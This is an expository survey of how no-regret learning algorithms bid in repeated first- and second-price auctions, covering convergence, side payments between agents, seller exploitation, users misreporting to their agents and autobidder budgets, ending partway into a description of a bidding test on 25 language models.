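Multiplicative weights starts every permitted bid with a weight of 1 and picks each bid with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies the weight of every bid *b*, including those it did not place, by e^(η*u*ₜ(*b*)), where η is the *learning rate*.

In this example, a high bidder with a valuation of 4 and a low bidder with a valuation of 2 compete in a second-price auction. Both bid in whole numbers, neither bids above its valuation, and the high bidder wins ties. The learning rate η is about 0.69, so a bid's weight doubles for every unit the bid would have earned. Real learning rates are far smaller. The bids in the table are one possible set of random draws.

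| Round | High bidder's bid | Low bidder's bid | High bidder's weights on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Low bidder's weights on 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, 8, 32, 32, 32 | 1, 4, 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1, 64, 256, 256, 256 | 1, 4, 8 |

In round 1 the low-value bidder wins at a price of 0 and gains 2. A bid of 2 would have gained the same, so the weights on both bids rise to 4. The high-value bidder loses, but any bid from 1 to 4 would have won at a price of 1 and gained 3, so the weights on those bids rise to 8. In round 2 the low-value bidder wins again, at a price of 1, and only its honest bid of 2 could have won.

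In round 3, however, the high bidder bids 3, which is more than the low bidder is allowed to bid. All three of the low bidder's possible bids would have earned zero, so its weights do not change. After this round, it bids honestly with probability 8/13 (62%), and its average bid is about 1.54.

The high bidder has earned 3 so far, while a fixed bid of 2, 3 or 4 would have earned 8, so its regret is 5. The low bidder has also earned 3, but no fixed bid would have earned it more, so its regret is already zero.

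### What low regret guarantees

When every bidder uses a no-regret algorithm, the record of play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are patterns of joint bidding, possibly coordinated, in which no bidder could gain on average by switching to one fixed bid.

Honest bidding leaves neither bidder with regret in the second-price auction, but so do many other bidding patterns. For example, the high bidder could always bid 3 and the low bidder always 0. The high bidder then wins for free and can't do better. The low bidder could win only by bidding above 3 and paying 3 for something worth 2 to it. Neither has any regret, and the seller earns nothing. In this example, low regret is therefore consistent with any price between 0 and 2, even when neither bidder ever bids above its valuation. To predict the bids, theorists have to study how particular algorithms behave on the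 way to equilibrium.

### Convergence to honest bids, and its failure

In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) prove that mean-based bidders learn to bid honestly in second-price auctions. In their model, each bidder's valuation changes at random every round, and the algorithm keeps a separate record for each valuation. All bidders begin with a long exploration phase in which they bid at random, regardless of their valuations.

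During exploration, a rival's bid can fall anywhere, so every dishonest bid sometimes earns less than the honest one. The honest bid therefore builds a lead in total payoff that grows steadily with the number of rounds. When exploration ends, a mean-based algorithm mostly plays the leading bid. The rivals now bid honestly too, but their valuations keep changing, so their bids still vary and the honest bid's lead keeps growing.

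The theorem puts the probability of an honest bid in a later round *t* at no less than

1 − *H*γₜ − 4 exp(−τ²*T*₀ / (32*n*²*H*²)),

where *H* is the number of bid levels, *n* the number of bidders and *T*₀ the length of the exploration phase. The number τ is a lower bound on how often the highest rival valuation takes any given level, and γₜ is the mean-based error, which fades with time. With two bidders and ten equally likely valuations, τ is 0.1, and the last term drops to 5% only after about 5.6 million rounds of random bidding. That is what the proof needs, not what the algorithms need: in simulations by Feng and colleagues, bids converged much faster than the theory predicts.

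Kolumbus and Nisan drop the exploration phase and hold the valuations fixed. They prove that two multiplicative-weights bidders then fail to reach honest bids, and in their simulation with valuations of 1 and 0.5, the high bidder wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27. Honest bids would have made the price 0.5. The argument follows the same course as the table:

1. For the low bidder, no bid ever earns more than the honest one, so the probability of bidding 0.5 never falls below its starting level.
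2. Whenever the low bidder does bid 0.5, any lower bid by the high bidder loses and any higher bid wins at a profit. The high bidder's probability of bidding 0.5 or less therefore shrinks geometrically.
3. The expected number of rounds in which the high bidder bids that low is finite, however long the auctions continue.
4. The low bidder's weights can change only in those rounds. Afterwards all of its bids lose and earn zero, so nothing pushes them up towards 0.5.

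The low bidder's bids average 0.27, only slightly above the 0.25 that an even spread between 0 and 0.5 would give, so the algorithm's bidding has barely changed since the start. The average is slightly higher because the algorithm's weights still reflect the early rounds, when a higher bid sometimes won. This misreport costs the low bidder's user practically nothing, since an honest bid would also have lost, but the seller loses nearly half the revenue.

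The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about both the exploration phase and the valuations. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference in results mainly to whether the bidders' ranking stays the same. When valuations change every round, a bidder that loses one round may win a later one and so keeps receiving evidence about its bids, whereas a bidder that always comes second eventually stops receiving it. Exploration can also help when valuations are fixed, since a long enough random phase should give the low bidder's honest bid a large lead over its other bids before the bidder's weights stop changing.

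The model that better fits online advertising depends on the market. Aggarwal and colleagues defend fixed valuations because many auctions take place every second, while an advertiser's valuation may hold steady for a day or a week. Kolumbus and Nisan acknowledge that real auctions may include many advertisers with varying valuations, which should make the lost revenue smaller than in their simulations. The failure is most likely where the same few bidders meet repeatedly and one of them values the item clearly more than the rest.

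### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so both bidders keep learning. Suppose the low bidder in the table spread its bids between 0 and 2. The high bidder could then save money by bidding below 2. But the low bidder could then win at a profit by bidding a little more, so its algorithm would put more weight on higher bids. Both bidders stop adjusting only when the low bidder bids about 2 and the high bidder bids just above that.

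Kolumbus and Nisan prove a version of this for two mean-based, no-regret bidders. If the long-run distribution of bids converges, the bidder with the higher valuation wins with a probability approaching 1 and pays the second-highest valuation, to within one bid step. Honest bidders would reach the same outcome in a second-price auction. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the theorem to auctions with a *reserve price*, the lowest price the seller will accept. The winning bid then almost always converges to the reserve or the second-highest valuation, whichever is greater.

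Low regret alone is not enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose two bidders both have a valuation of 1 and always place equal bids, which are 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each wins half the time and earns about 0.271 per round. A fixed bid just above any of the four levels would earn no more than 0.27. The pattern is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although the seller receives an average of 0.46 instead of 1. Kolumbus and Nisan note that one can even design no-regret algorithms to follow such a schedule, as long as the other bidder does too. Mean-based algorithms can't settle into this pattern, because they stop using any bid that does worse than some other bid against every bid the rival still plays.

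The theorem also does not establish whether the bids converge. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations of multiplicative weights with two advertising slots for sale instead of one, the bids did not converge, and the seller received 31% of the total value, slightly below the 33% it would receive in the ordinary equilibrium.

Three papers from 2026 narrow this gap for a single item by studying other kinds of algorithm. In *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026) prove a result for *online gradient ascent* without assuming convergence. This algorithm shifts its bid probabilities a small step in the direction that would have raised its latest expected earnings. If the two bidders with the highest valuations use it, and the others bid in any way that never exceeds their valuations, average revenue ends up no more than two bid steps below the second-highest valuation.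 Earlier proofs did not apply to gradient ascent because it is not mean-based and, in some games, keeps playing actions that are always worse than some other action.

Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, bound how long a seller has to wait for revenue to approach the second-highest valuation when bidders use algorithms with low *swap regret*. Such an algorithm would have gained little by replacing every use of one bid with another, which is a stricter test than comparison with a single fixed bid. If bids are multiples of 1/*k*, revenue comes within about 3/*k* + ε of the second-highest valuation after a number of rounds proportional to *k*⁵/ε². Extending the older arguments would have given a bound on the number of rounds that grows faster than any fixed power of *k*.

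Even so, *k*⁵/ε² is very large for a fine grid. With *k* = 100 and ε = 0.01, it equals 10¹⁴ rounds, which would take more than 3,000 years at one auction per millisecond. For some specialised algorithms the corresponding expression is *k*²*n*/ε, which gives 2 million rounds for two bidders, or about half an hour. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the bidders in Ipsen and Skoulakis's experiments converged faster than the analysis implies.

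When valuations are private and change from round to round, the benchmark is the equilibrium bid, which is below the bidder's valuation. Feng and colleagues prove that two mean-based bidders reach it after an exploration phase if valuations are evenly distributed. For many other distributions, outcomes far from equilibrium can satisfy the no-regret condition, however fine the bid grid. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, define a smaller set of outcomes that gradient learners can reach, and compute its size. In many of the auctions they study, this set shrinks towards the equilibrium as the grid gets finer, which helps explain why gradient learners do well in simulations. They do not have a general proof of convergence.

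### Learning rates and randomised auctions

For second-price auctions, Aggarwal and colleagues show that Kolumbus and Nisan's result depends on how fast the two bidders learn. The high bidder needs roughly 1/η(high) rounds to learn to bid above its rival, where η(high) is its learning rate. During that time the low bidder's honest bid builds a lead proportional to 1/η(high). Multiplicative weights turns this lead into a ratio of weights of about

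exp(*c* × η(low)/η(high)),

where *c* depends on the valuations and the bid grid. If the two rates are similar, the ratio stays bounded and the low bidder continues to underbid. If the low bidder's rate is larger by a factor that grows without limit as *T* increases, its bids become honest. In the table, suppose the low bidder's weights had quadrupled for every unit instead of doubling. The same three rounds would have left them at 1, 16 and 64, and the probability of an honest bid would be 79% instead of 62%.

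A seller can't count on the lower-valuation bidder learning faster, because the users or their software vendors choose the learning rates. If they choose them before the valuations are known, the chance that the lower-valuation bidder is the faster learner is at most one-half. Aggarwal and colleagues also prove that the same problem occurs beyond the second-price auction, in any truthful auction that does not use chance, as long as the winner makes a profit when both bid honestly.

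They fix this by ensuring that the losing bidder's bid always matters a little. An auction is *strictly* truthful if the honest bid earns more than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. In their example, valuations lie between 0 and 1. The auctioneer picks one of two bidders with a fair coin toss and gives that bidder the item with a probability equal to the bid. A bid of *b* then wins with probability *b*/2, and the expected payment that makes the auction truthful is *b*²/4, ignoring the bid grid. A bidder with valuation *v* earns *vb*/2 − *b*²/4 on average, which is largest at *b* = *v*. Any other bid earns (*v* − *b*)²/4 less.

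This auction would work poorly on its own, because the item often goes to the wrong bidder or to nobody. But the auctioneer can run it with a small probability *q* and hold an ordinary second-price auction the rest of the time. A low bidder with a valuation of 0.5 then loses *q*/16 per round on average by bidding 0, however high its rival bids. These small losses add up, and Aggarwal and colleagues prove that every mean-based algorithm eventually bids honestly. As *T* grows, *q* can shrink towards zero, so the mixed auction can be as close to a second-price auction as the auctioneer wants. Users also gain almost nothing by misinforming agents that bid in it.

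Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that, under standard conditions on the distribution of valuations, no auction earns more from rational bidders than a second-price auction with the right reserve price. When learning bidders fail to bid honestly, this auction earns less than Myerson's formula predicts, and the shortfall per auction does not vanish as *T* grows. The shortfall arises because the price depends on the losing bid, which is too low, whenever both valuations exceed the reserve. Mixing in a strictly truthful auction restores Myerson's revenue in the limit, so randomised auctions earn more from learning bidders than the auction that is optimal for rational bidders.

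Over a finite number of rounds, bidders learn sooner with a larger *q*, but the auctioneer wastes more sales. Aggarwal and colleagues measure how far the seller's total revenue falls short of that from a second-price auction with honest bidders. If the seller must use one auction throughout, the shortfall grows at least as fast as *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of rounds. If the seller runs the strictly truthful auction first and then switches once to the second-price auction, the shortfall grows roughly with √*T*. For a million rounds, *T*^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √*T* is 1,000, though the actual shortfalls also depend on constant factors. The switching time has to be fixed in advance, because a rule that reacted to bids would give bidders a new reason to misreport.

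### Bidders who pay one another

These repairs assume that bidders interact only through the auction. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each user instruct an agent to pay the other agents according to what they bid. The agents then learn as usual, counting these payments as part of their earnings.

In a second-price auction, every losing bid earns zero, so a tiny payment can determine which losing bid a bidder learns to make. Suppose the high bidder in the table pays the low bidder 0.01 whenever the low bidder bids 0. Once the high bidder reliably bids its valuation of 4, the low bidder earns 0.01 by bidding 0 and nothing by bidding 1 or 2. The low bidder's bids fall to 0, and the high bidder gets the item for 0.01 instead of 2.

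Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this holds for any no-regret algorithms and any number of bidders, provided the two highest valuations differ. They also show that such payments can be an approximate equilibrium, in which no user could gain more than a negligible amount by choosing another payment policy. This requires the high bidder's user to also commit the agent to paying the others a large sum whenever it bids anything but its valuation. The agent therefore always bids its valuation, and rivals can't profitably bribe it to bid less. The seller's revenue falls to zero.

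Mixing in a strictly truthful auction with a small probability *q* does little to stop a high bidder from paying a low bidder to bid 0. With *q* = 0.01, a low bidder with a valuation of 0.5 gains only about 0.0006 per round by bidding honestly instead of bidding 0. Any larger payment would make bidding 0 more profitable, and the high bidder could save up to 0.5 on the price.

First-price auctions are more resistant but still vulnerable. The best simple policy for the high bidder is to pay the low bidder half of the low bidder's valuation whenever that bidder bids 0. With valuations of 1 and 0.5, the paper's formulas imply that the high bidder earns 0.5625 per round, up from 0.5, and the low bidder earns 0.25, up from nothing. The low bidder bids 0 three-quarters of the time and wins about 18% of the auctions. The seller's revenue drops from 0.5 to about 0.1.

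All of this requires agents that can observe one another's bids and transfer money, and users who leave their payment policies in place long enough for the agents to learn. The law already addresses side payments between human bidders, but Kolumbus and colleagues argue that the rules for software agents are much less clear. They point to blockchain platforms as a place where agents could make such payments easily.

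### Sellers who exploit learning buyers

A seller who knows how a buyer's algorithm learns can exploit it by changing the terms of sale over time. Braverman and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who values the item at 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. A fixed price earns the seller at most 1/4 per round on average.

Instead, the seller accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 always wins, and the price is 0 in the first half of the rounds and 1 in the second half. The buyer uses a mean-based algorithm with a separate record for each valuation:

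- With a valuation of 1, bidding 1 never loses money, so the buyer does so throughout.
- With a valuation of 1/2, bidding 1 earns 1/2 per round while the item is free and then loses 1/2 per round. The early lead lasts until the very end, so the buyer keeps paying 1 for something worth 1/2.
- With a valuation of 1/4, bidding 1 earns 1/4 per round and then loses 3/4 per round. The lead is gone two-thirds of the way through, and the buyer stops.

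The seller collects *T*/6 while the buyer still bids 1 at every valuation, and another *T*/6 in the final third, when the buyer bids 1 half of the time. The total is *T*/3, compared with *T*/4 from a fixed price. The buyer has no regret at any valuation, since its total payoff at a valuation of 1/2 is zero, the same as it would have earned from a fixed bid of 0.

With a more elaborate schedule, the seller can collect nearly the buyer's full valuation in every round, for a total of nearly *T*/2 in this example. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers. The schedule depends on getting the buyer to bid above its valuation. A buyer that never overbids is less vulnerable, but the seller can still exploit it. In the same example, a first-price auction with a reserve that falls from 1/2 to 1/4 after a third of the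 rounds earns the seller 7*T*/24, because a buyer with a valuation of 1 keeps bidding 1/2 even after the reserve falls.

Braverman and colleagues also found a defence. With a valuation of 1/2, the buyer would have done better to act as it did with a valuation of 1/4, when it stopped buying sooner. They construct an algorithm that also has no regret relative to copying its behaviour at lower valuations. In effect, the buyer could not have gained by reporting a lower valuation, which is close to the condition that defines a truthful auction. The seller can therefore earn no more in the long run than Myerson's revenue, which a fixed price achieves when there is one buyer. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) calls an algorithm with this property *strategically robust*.

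Later work found simpler robust algorithms. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) proves that online gradient ascent limits the seller to Myerson's revenue plus a total excess that grows with √*T*. The algorithm learns one bidding rule for all valuations, in which a higher valuation never leads to a lower bid. Zhao (2026) shows in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* that formulating the problem as learning such a rule matters more than the choice of algorithm.

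In Zhao's version, the algorithm adjusts the share of valuations that lead to each bid. For example, a rule might assign the lowest half of valuations to a bid of 0, the next quarter to 1/2 and the top quarter to 1. Any no-regret algorithm that learns these shares from the gradient of its expected earnings, such as multiplicative weights, is strategically robust. The proof compares the seller's revenue in each round with that of a specially constructed truthful auction, and shows that the buyers' regret bounds the difference. The result holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing. The schedule in the example meets both conditions, so it would not work against these algorithms.

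### Bidders with budgets

Most of these theorems leave out budgets and target returns, which many autobidders handle by multiplying every valuation by a factor they adjust over time. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, ask whether all such bidders can have low regret at once in repeated second-price auctions. They measure regret against the best set of items a bidder could have bought within its constraint, given the rivals' bids.

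They prove that no efficient procedure can guarantee low regret for every bidder in every market, even if the platform sets all the factors centrally. The proof shows that a bidder whose factor keeps swinging must have high regret. Low regret for everyone would therefore require stable factors, from which one could read off an equilibrium. But finding that equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and no efficient algorithm is known for any PPAD-hard problem. In simulations with only three bidders, the factors produced by two widely used families of algorithms cycled, and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

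This is a worst-case result, and some markets have enough structure for the factors to settle. Yang and colleagues also cite a guarantee by Gaitonde and co-authors that holds even if the factors don't settle. If all bidders adjust their factors by a gradient method, the total value they obtain, counting each bidder's value only up to what that bidder can afford, is at least half the maximum possible.

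## When users gain by misinforming their own agents

The theorems on learning bidders mostly assume that each agent uses its user's true valuation. But the user supplies that valuation and can misstate it. With several common kinds of agent, users gain by doing so, even though the agent performs well by the usual measure, regret.

### The meta-game

Kolumbus and Nisan model the contest between users as a *meta-game* with three steps:

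1. Each user enters a report into an agent, such as a valuation or a production cost.
2. The agents play the underlying game for *T* rounds, and each tries to maximise payoffs calculated from the report it received.
3. Each user earns the average payoff from those rounds, calculated from the *true* valuation or cost.

A meta-game is *manipulation-free* if it is an equilibrium for all users to report honestly, meaning that no user can gain by being the only one to misreport.

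In some games, a user can gain by misreporting their interests to their own no-regret agent. Such an agent does about as well as the best fixed response to whatever the others do, and an honest report makes it respond in the user's true interest. But rival agents learn from what this agent does, so a user who changes the report also changes what the rivals learn. The agent's algorithm never gives up earnings now to influence a rival later, but the user can influence rivals through the choice of report.

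A market with two firms gives a simple example of the effect. Each firm's agent decides how much to produce, the price is 1 minus total output, and each unit really costs 1/2 to make. No-regret agents settle on the equilibrium for whatever costs the firms report to them.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms report 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
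| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| Both firms report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces too much. That alone would lower firm 1's profit, but firm 2's agent responds by cutting its output, and firm 1 comes out ahead. Firm 2 has the same incentive to understate its cost. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both firms report a cost of 2/5, and each earns 28% less than if both had been honest.

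The model assumes that users choose their reports once and do not change them until the agents have settled. Kolumbus and colleagues also use such a model, and they leave open how users would reach an equilibrium.

### Exaggeration in second-price auctions

Suppose one user values an item at 0.4, a rival values it at 0.5, and both have agents that use multiplicative weights to bid in a long series of second-price auctions. If both users report their values honestly to their agents, the first user loses almost every auction and earns nothing. If the first user reports a value of 1 instead, the agents bid as they did in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation with valuations of 1 and 0.5. The first user then wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, gaining about 0.13 per win on average.

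If the rival's agent had bid its full 0.5, the user would have lost 0.1 per auction from the same exaggeration. The user gains from the false report only because it keeps the rival's agent from learning to bid more.

Larger exaggerations work better. An agent whose user reports a value of 10 seldom bids below 0.5, so the rival's agent wins even fewer of the early auctions from which it would learn to bid higher. The average price then approaches 0.25, half of the rival's report.

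The meta-game has many equilibria. In each, one user reports the highest valuation the system accepts, and the other reports anything up to slightly less than twice the first user's true valuation. Above that limit, the price would exceed what the item is worth to the winner. The losing user earns nothing whichever number they report in this range, so they have no particular reason to choose one over another. But the seller's revenue is about half of that number, so Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that they can't predict the revenue.

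The item may also go to the user who values it less. If a user who values the item at 0.4 reports a value of 10, a user who values it at 0.5 can win regularly only by reporting more than 10, and would then pay about 5 on average.

### First-price auctions

In first-price auctions between two mean-based agents whose bids settle down, the higher report wins at a price close to the lower one. Their users' reports therefore work like bids in a second-price auction, and honesty is best whatever the other user does. If the user who values the item at 0.4 reported 1, they would win at about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time. So users should be honest with these agents in first-price auctions, even though bidding one's true value there is a mistake. They may gain by lying to them in second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is optimal.

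The result for first-price auctions doesn't extend to two items. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one. Both users valued a click at 1. Their agents' bids rose together in small steps until they reached half of the lower reported valuation. Then one agent dropped its bid to 0 and got the lower slot for almost nothing, and the bids started to climb again.

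A user who reports about 0.54 stops the climb at about 0.27. In the meta-game's equilibrium, one user does this and the other reports the highest possible valuation. The agent with the low report then bids close to 0 nearly all the time and gets the lower slot, worth 0.5, for almost nothing. The other agent gets the top slot at an average price of 1/6, which leaves its user 5/6. Together the users keep 4/3 of a total value of 3/2, or 89%. The seller gets the other 11%, down from 31% under honest reports.

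Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but both lose money if they both exaggerate. The calculation depends on a formula for the agents' bids that closely matches the simulations, but Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved that the agents must bid this way.

As *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* explains, a user can also gain by misreporting to any mean-based agent when there is only a single item, if the user's valuation changes from round to round. For example, against the seller who gives the item away for the first half of the rounds and then charges 1, a user who reported 1/4 in the rounds when the item was worth 1/2 would average a surplus of 1/6 in those rounds instead of nothing.

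The version of online gradient ascent that protects buyers from such sellers also limits what users can gain by misinforming their own agents. Over *T* auctions, a misreport can add at most a total proportional to √*T*, so the average gain per auction shrinks to zero as *T* grows. The guarantee takes the rival bids as they actually occurred, so it limits gains from better-aimed bids but not gains from changing what a rival's agent learns, which is how users profit in the second-price case.

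### Budgets and target costs

Advertisers usually give their autobidders a budget or a target cost per sale. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) study advertisers who want as much value as possible within such a limit. The advertisers first report their limits to their autobidders, which then reach an equilibrium across all the auctions. An auction is *auto-bidding incentive compatible* if, in every equilibrium, no advertiser could get more value by reporting a different limit.

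Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that an advertiser can sometimes gain by giving its agent a spending limit below the true one, even though an agent with less money would be expected to win less. Overstating the limit is less interesting, because an advertiser who spends more than the true limit counts as having failed. The result holds for first-price auctions, second-price auctions and a broad class of other truthful auctions, including randomised ones. The class covers those that always sell the item, treat bidders alike and give the same result if every bid is multiplied by the same number.

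The second-price counterexample has four advertising slots and two advertisers, with budgets of 20 and 49. Each agent bids *uniformly*, multiplying every slot's value by a single number.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| Bids of 1 and 2 if advertiser 1 reports 20 | 1.47, 0.91 | 28, 18.20 | 21, 22.75 | 14, 91 |
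| Bids of 1 and 2 if advertiser 1 reports 10 | 2.1, 0.22 | 40, 4.35 | 30, 5.43 | 20, 21.74 |

With the honest report, advertiser 1 wins slots 1 and 2, worth 42.1, and pays 19.11. It can't afford another 22.75 for slot 3. Advertiser 2 wins slots 3 and 4 for 35 and can't afford another 28 for slot 2.

With the false report of 10, advertiser 1 wins slots 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, and pays 10. Its agent now bids the full value of every slot, so slots 3 and 4 together would cost advertiser 2 50, just over its budget. Advertiser 2 therefore wins only slot 4, and its low bids make the other three slots cheap.

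The better outcome is also possible after an honest report. If the agents placed the bids in the last row, advertiser 1 could pay the 10 out of its true budget of 20 but still couldn't afford slot 4, so neither agent would have reason to change its multiplier. The false report rules out the worse outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that after a report of 10, the better outcome is the only equilibrium, as long as agents never bid above a slot's value.

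Auto-bidding incentive compatibility does hold for first-price auctions in which every agent must bid uniformly. If one advertiser reports a higher budget, the old multipliers still keep everyone within their limits. The equilibrium always uses the highest multipliers that do so, so every multiplier stays the same or rises. The other advertisers face prices at least as high as before and can't win anything new, so only the advertiser who raised its report can gain slots.

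The drawback of this protection is that uniform bidding works poorly in a first-price auction. An agent with more freedom would bid just enough to beat the rival on each slot. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers might respond by splitting one campaign into several with different limits. They might also move to a vendor whose software bids more flexibly.

The failures also occur only with somewhat unusual valuations. With two advertisers and a very large number of small slots, advertiser 1 wins every slot that it values sufficiently more than advertiser 2 does, and the two budgets determine the cut-off. Honesty is best if raising advertiser 1's budget always moves the cut-off in its favour. In the first-price counterexample it doesn't, and one pair of budgets is consistent with three different cut-offs. Alimohammadi and colleagues show that such cases don't occur when the two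 advertisers' valuations rise together closely enough across slots. They infer that incentives to misreport are weak where competition is intense for every slot. First-price and second-price auctions give identical outcomes in this model, so a platform couldn't restore honesty by switching between them.

### Which equilibrium advertisers expect

The definition is strict when a report can lead to several equilibria. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) points out that the definition requires the worst outcome of honesty to be at least as good as the best outcome of any misreport. The paper proposes two alternatives, in which a pessimistic advertiser compares the worst outcome of each report and an optimistic advertiser compares the best.

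The second-price auction provably passes both tests for advertisers with target costs. The result holds for two advertisers when agents bid uniformly, and for any number of advertisers when agents may bid any amount on each slot. The result for unrestricted bids is less reassuring than it sounds, because its proof relies on bids that real autobidders may never place. It constructs bad outcomes for the misreporting advertiser by letting rivals place unlimited bids on slots they are sure to win cheaply.

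The theorem doesn't cover budgets, and in the four-slot example a pessimistic advertiser still gains by falsely reporting 10. The only outcome after that report is worth 72.1, while the worst outcome after an honest report is worth at most 42.1.

Some advertisers can't report their preferences accurately because a single budget doesn't show, for example, that the hundredth sale is worth less to a firm than the first. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, therefore study how much harm strategic reports do, assuming first-price auctions and uniform bidding. They measure outcomes by *liquid welfare*, the total that advertisers would be willing to pay for what they receive. Any equilibrium in which advertisers choose their reports without randomising achieves at least half of the maximum liquid welfare. The guarantee falls to a quarter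 if reports are randomised or preferences are private.

This is because market share is cheap to gain at first but becomes very expensive. If an advertiser has one rival for a type of slot, and the rival's budget is 1, a budget of 9 wins 90% of the slots, but winning 99% takes a budget of 99. An advertiser with far too few slots can therefore improve its position at moderate cost, unless prices are already high. High prices mean that the winners are paying a lot, which sets a lower bound on liquid welfare. The guarantee depends on advertisers being able to set budgets. If they can only set maximum bids, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

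### Within-range regret

Dube derives a general formula for what a user can gain. Let π(*t*) be the bid that an agent places when its user reports *t*, and let *U*(*b*) be the expected payoff of bid *b* to a user with valuation *v*, given how the other participants bid. The *reachable* bids are those that some report would produce. The agent's *within-range regret* is the payoff of the best reachable bid minus the payoff of the bid that follows an honest report:

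*W* = max over reachable *b* of *U*(*b*) − *U*(π(*v*)).

The manipulation gain from misreporting to the agent is

*G* = max over reports *t* of *U*(π(*t*)) − *U*(π(*v*)).

The reachable bids are exactly the values of π(*t*) over all possible reports *t*, so the two maxima are equal. Both expressions subtract the same honest payoff, so *G* = *W*.

The proof mostly restates the definitions, and Dube presents the identity only as a generalisation and renaming of what Kolumbus and Nisan found. The identity is still useful for separating two ways an agent can fall short. An agent that bids 10 whatever its user reports has no within-range regret, because lying to it achieves nothing, but its bid may be terrible. In 60,000 randomly generated games, within-range regret was smaller than the agent's full regret over all possible actions in 58% of cases.

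The identity also shows why no auction format guarantees that users will be honest with their agents. The table gives the most that a user can gain by misreporting to an agent that bids for them, again with a valuation of 0.8 and one rival whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Agent | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Bids the reported valuation | 0.16 | 0 |
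| Bids half the reported valuation | 0 | 0.08 |

For a user who values the item at 0.8, the best bid is 0.4 in the first-price auction and 0.8 in the second-price auction. If the agent bids whatever value the user reports, the user has to falsely report 0.4 to get the best first-price bid. If the agent bids half the reported value, an honest report produces the best first-price bid, but the user has to falsely report 1.6 to get the best second-price bid.

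Dube presents the results on learning agents and autobidders as further cases of the identity. They fit only if an agent's "action" means its whole course of bidding and the payoff includes the rival's reaction. In the example with valuations of 0.4 and 0.5, when both users report honestly, the rival's agent bids between 0.4 and 0.5. The user with the 0.4 valuation can't win at a profit against those bids, so within-range regret in each auction is zero. But that user gains 0.13 per auction by reporting 1, because the rival's agent then learns to bid differently. An auditor who measured regret while holding rivals' bids fixed would miss this gain.

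### Constraints on agents

A platform or vendor may restrict what an agent does, for instance by capping its bids. Dube considers restrictions that change the agent's chosen bid without making any new bid reachable, and proves that none can have all three of these properties when the user has a single best reachable bid:

- *Binding*: an honest report no longer produces the user's best bid.
- *Truthful*: no false report does better than the honest one.
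- *Capability-preserving*: some report still produces the user's best bid.

If some report would still lead the agent to make the best bid, and no report serves the user better than an honest one, then an honest report must also lead to that bid, so the restriction isn't binding.

When a restriction on an agent's bids makes an honest user worse off, a false report can recover part of the loss, but no report can recover the rest. A designer can shift the loss from one part to the other. If a cap only compresses high bids, users can still recover the loss by misreporting, so they gain from doing so. A strict maximum can make honesty optimal because no report can get the agent to bid above it, even when a higher bid would be better for the user.

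These results concern one user at a time, with the others reporting honestly, so little about equilibrium follows from them. Dube gives an example in which two users each earn 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both play safe, while a user who cooperates alone earns nothing. Playing safe is best against an honest opponent whose agent cooperates half the time, so a restriction that removes cooperation leaves each user's best action available. But the restriction also removes the best equilibrium and cuts their combined earnings from 8 to 6.

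### A test on 25 language models

In July 2026 Dube tested the idea on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300, so the best bid was half the client's valuation. Dube instructed each model to maximise the client's expected surplus. Without telling the models, Dube used software that left bids up to 40 unchanged and reduced any higher bid *b* to 40 + 0.4(*b* − 40).

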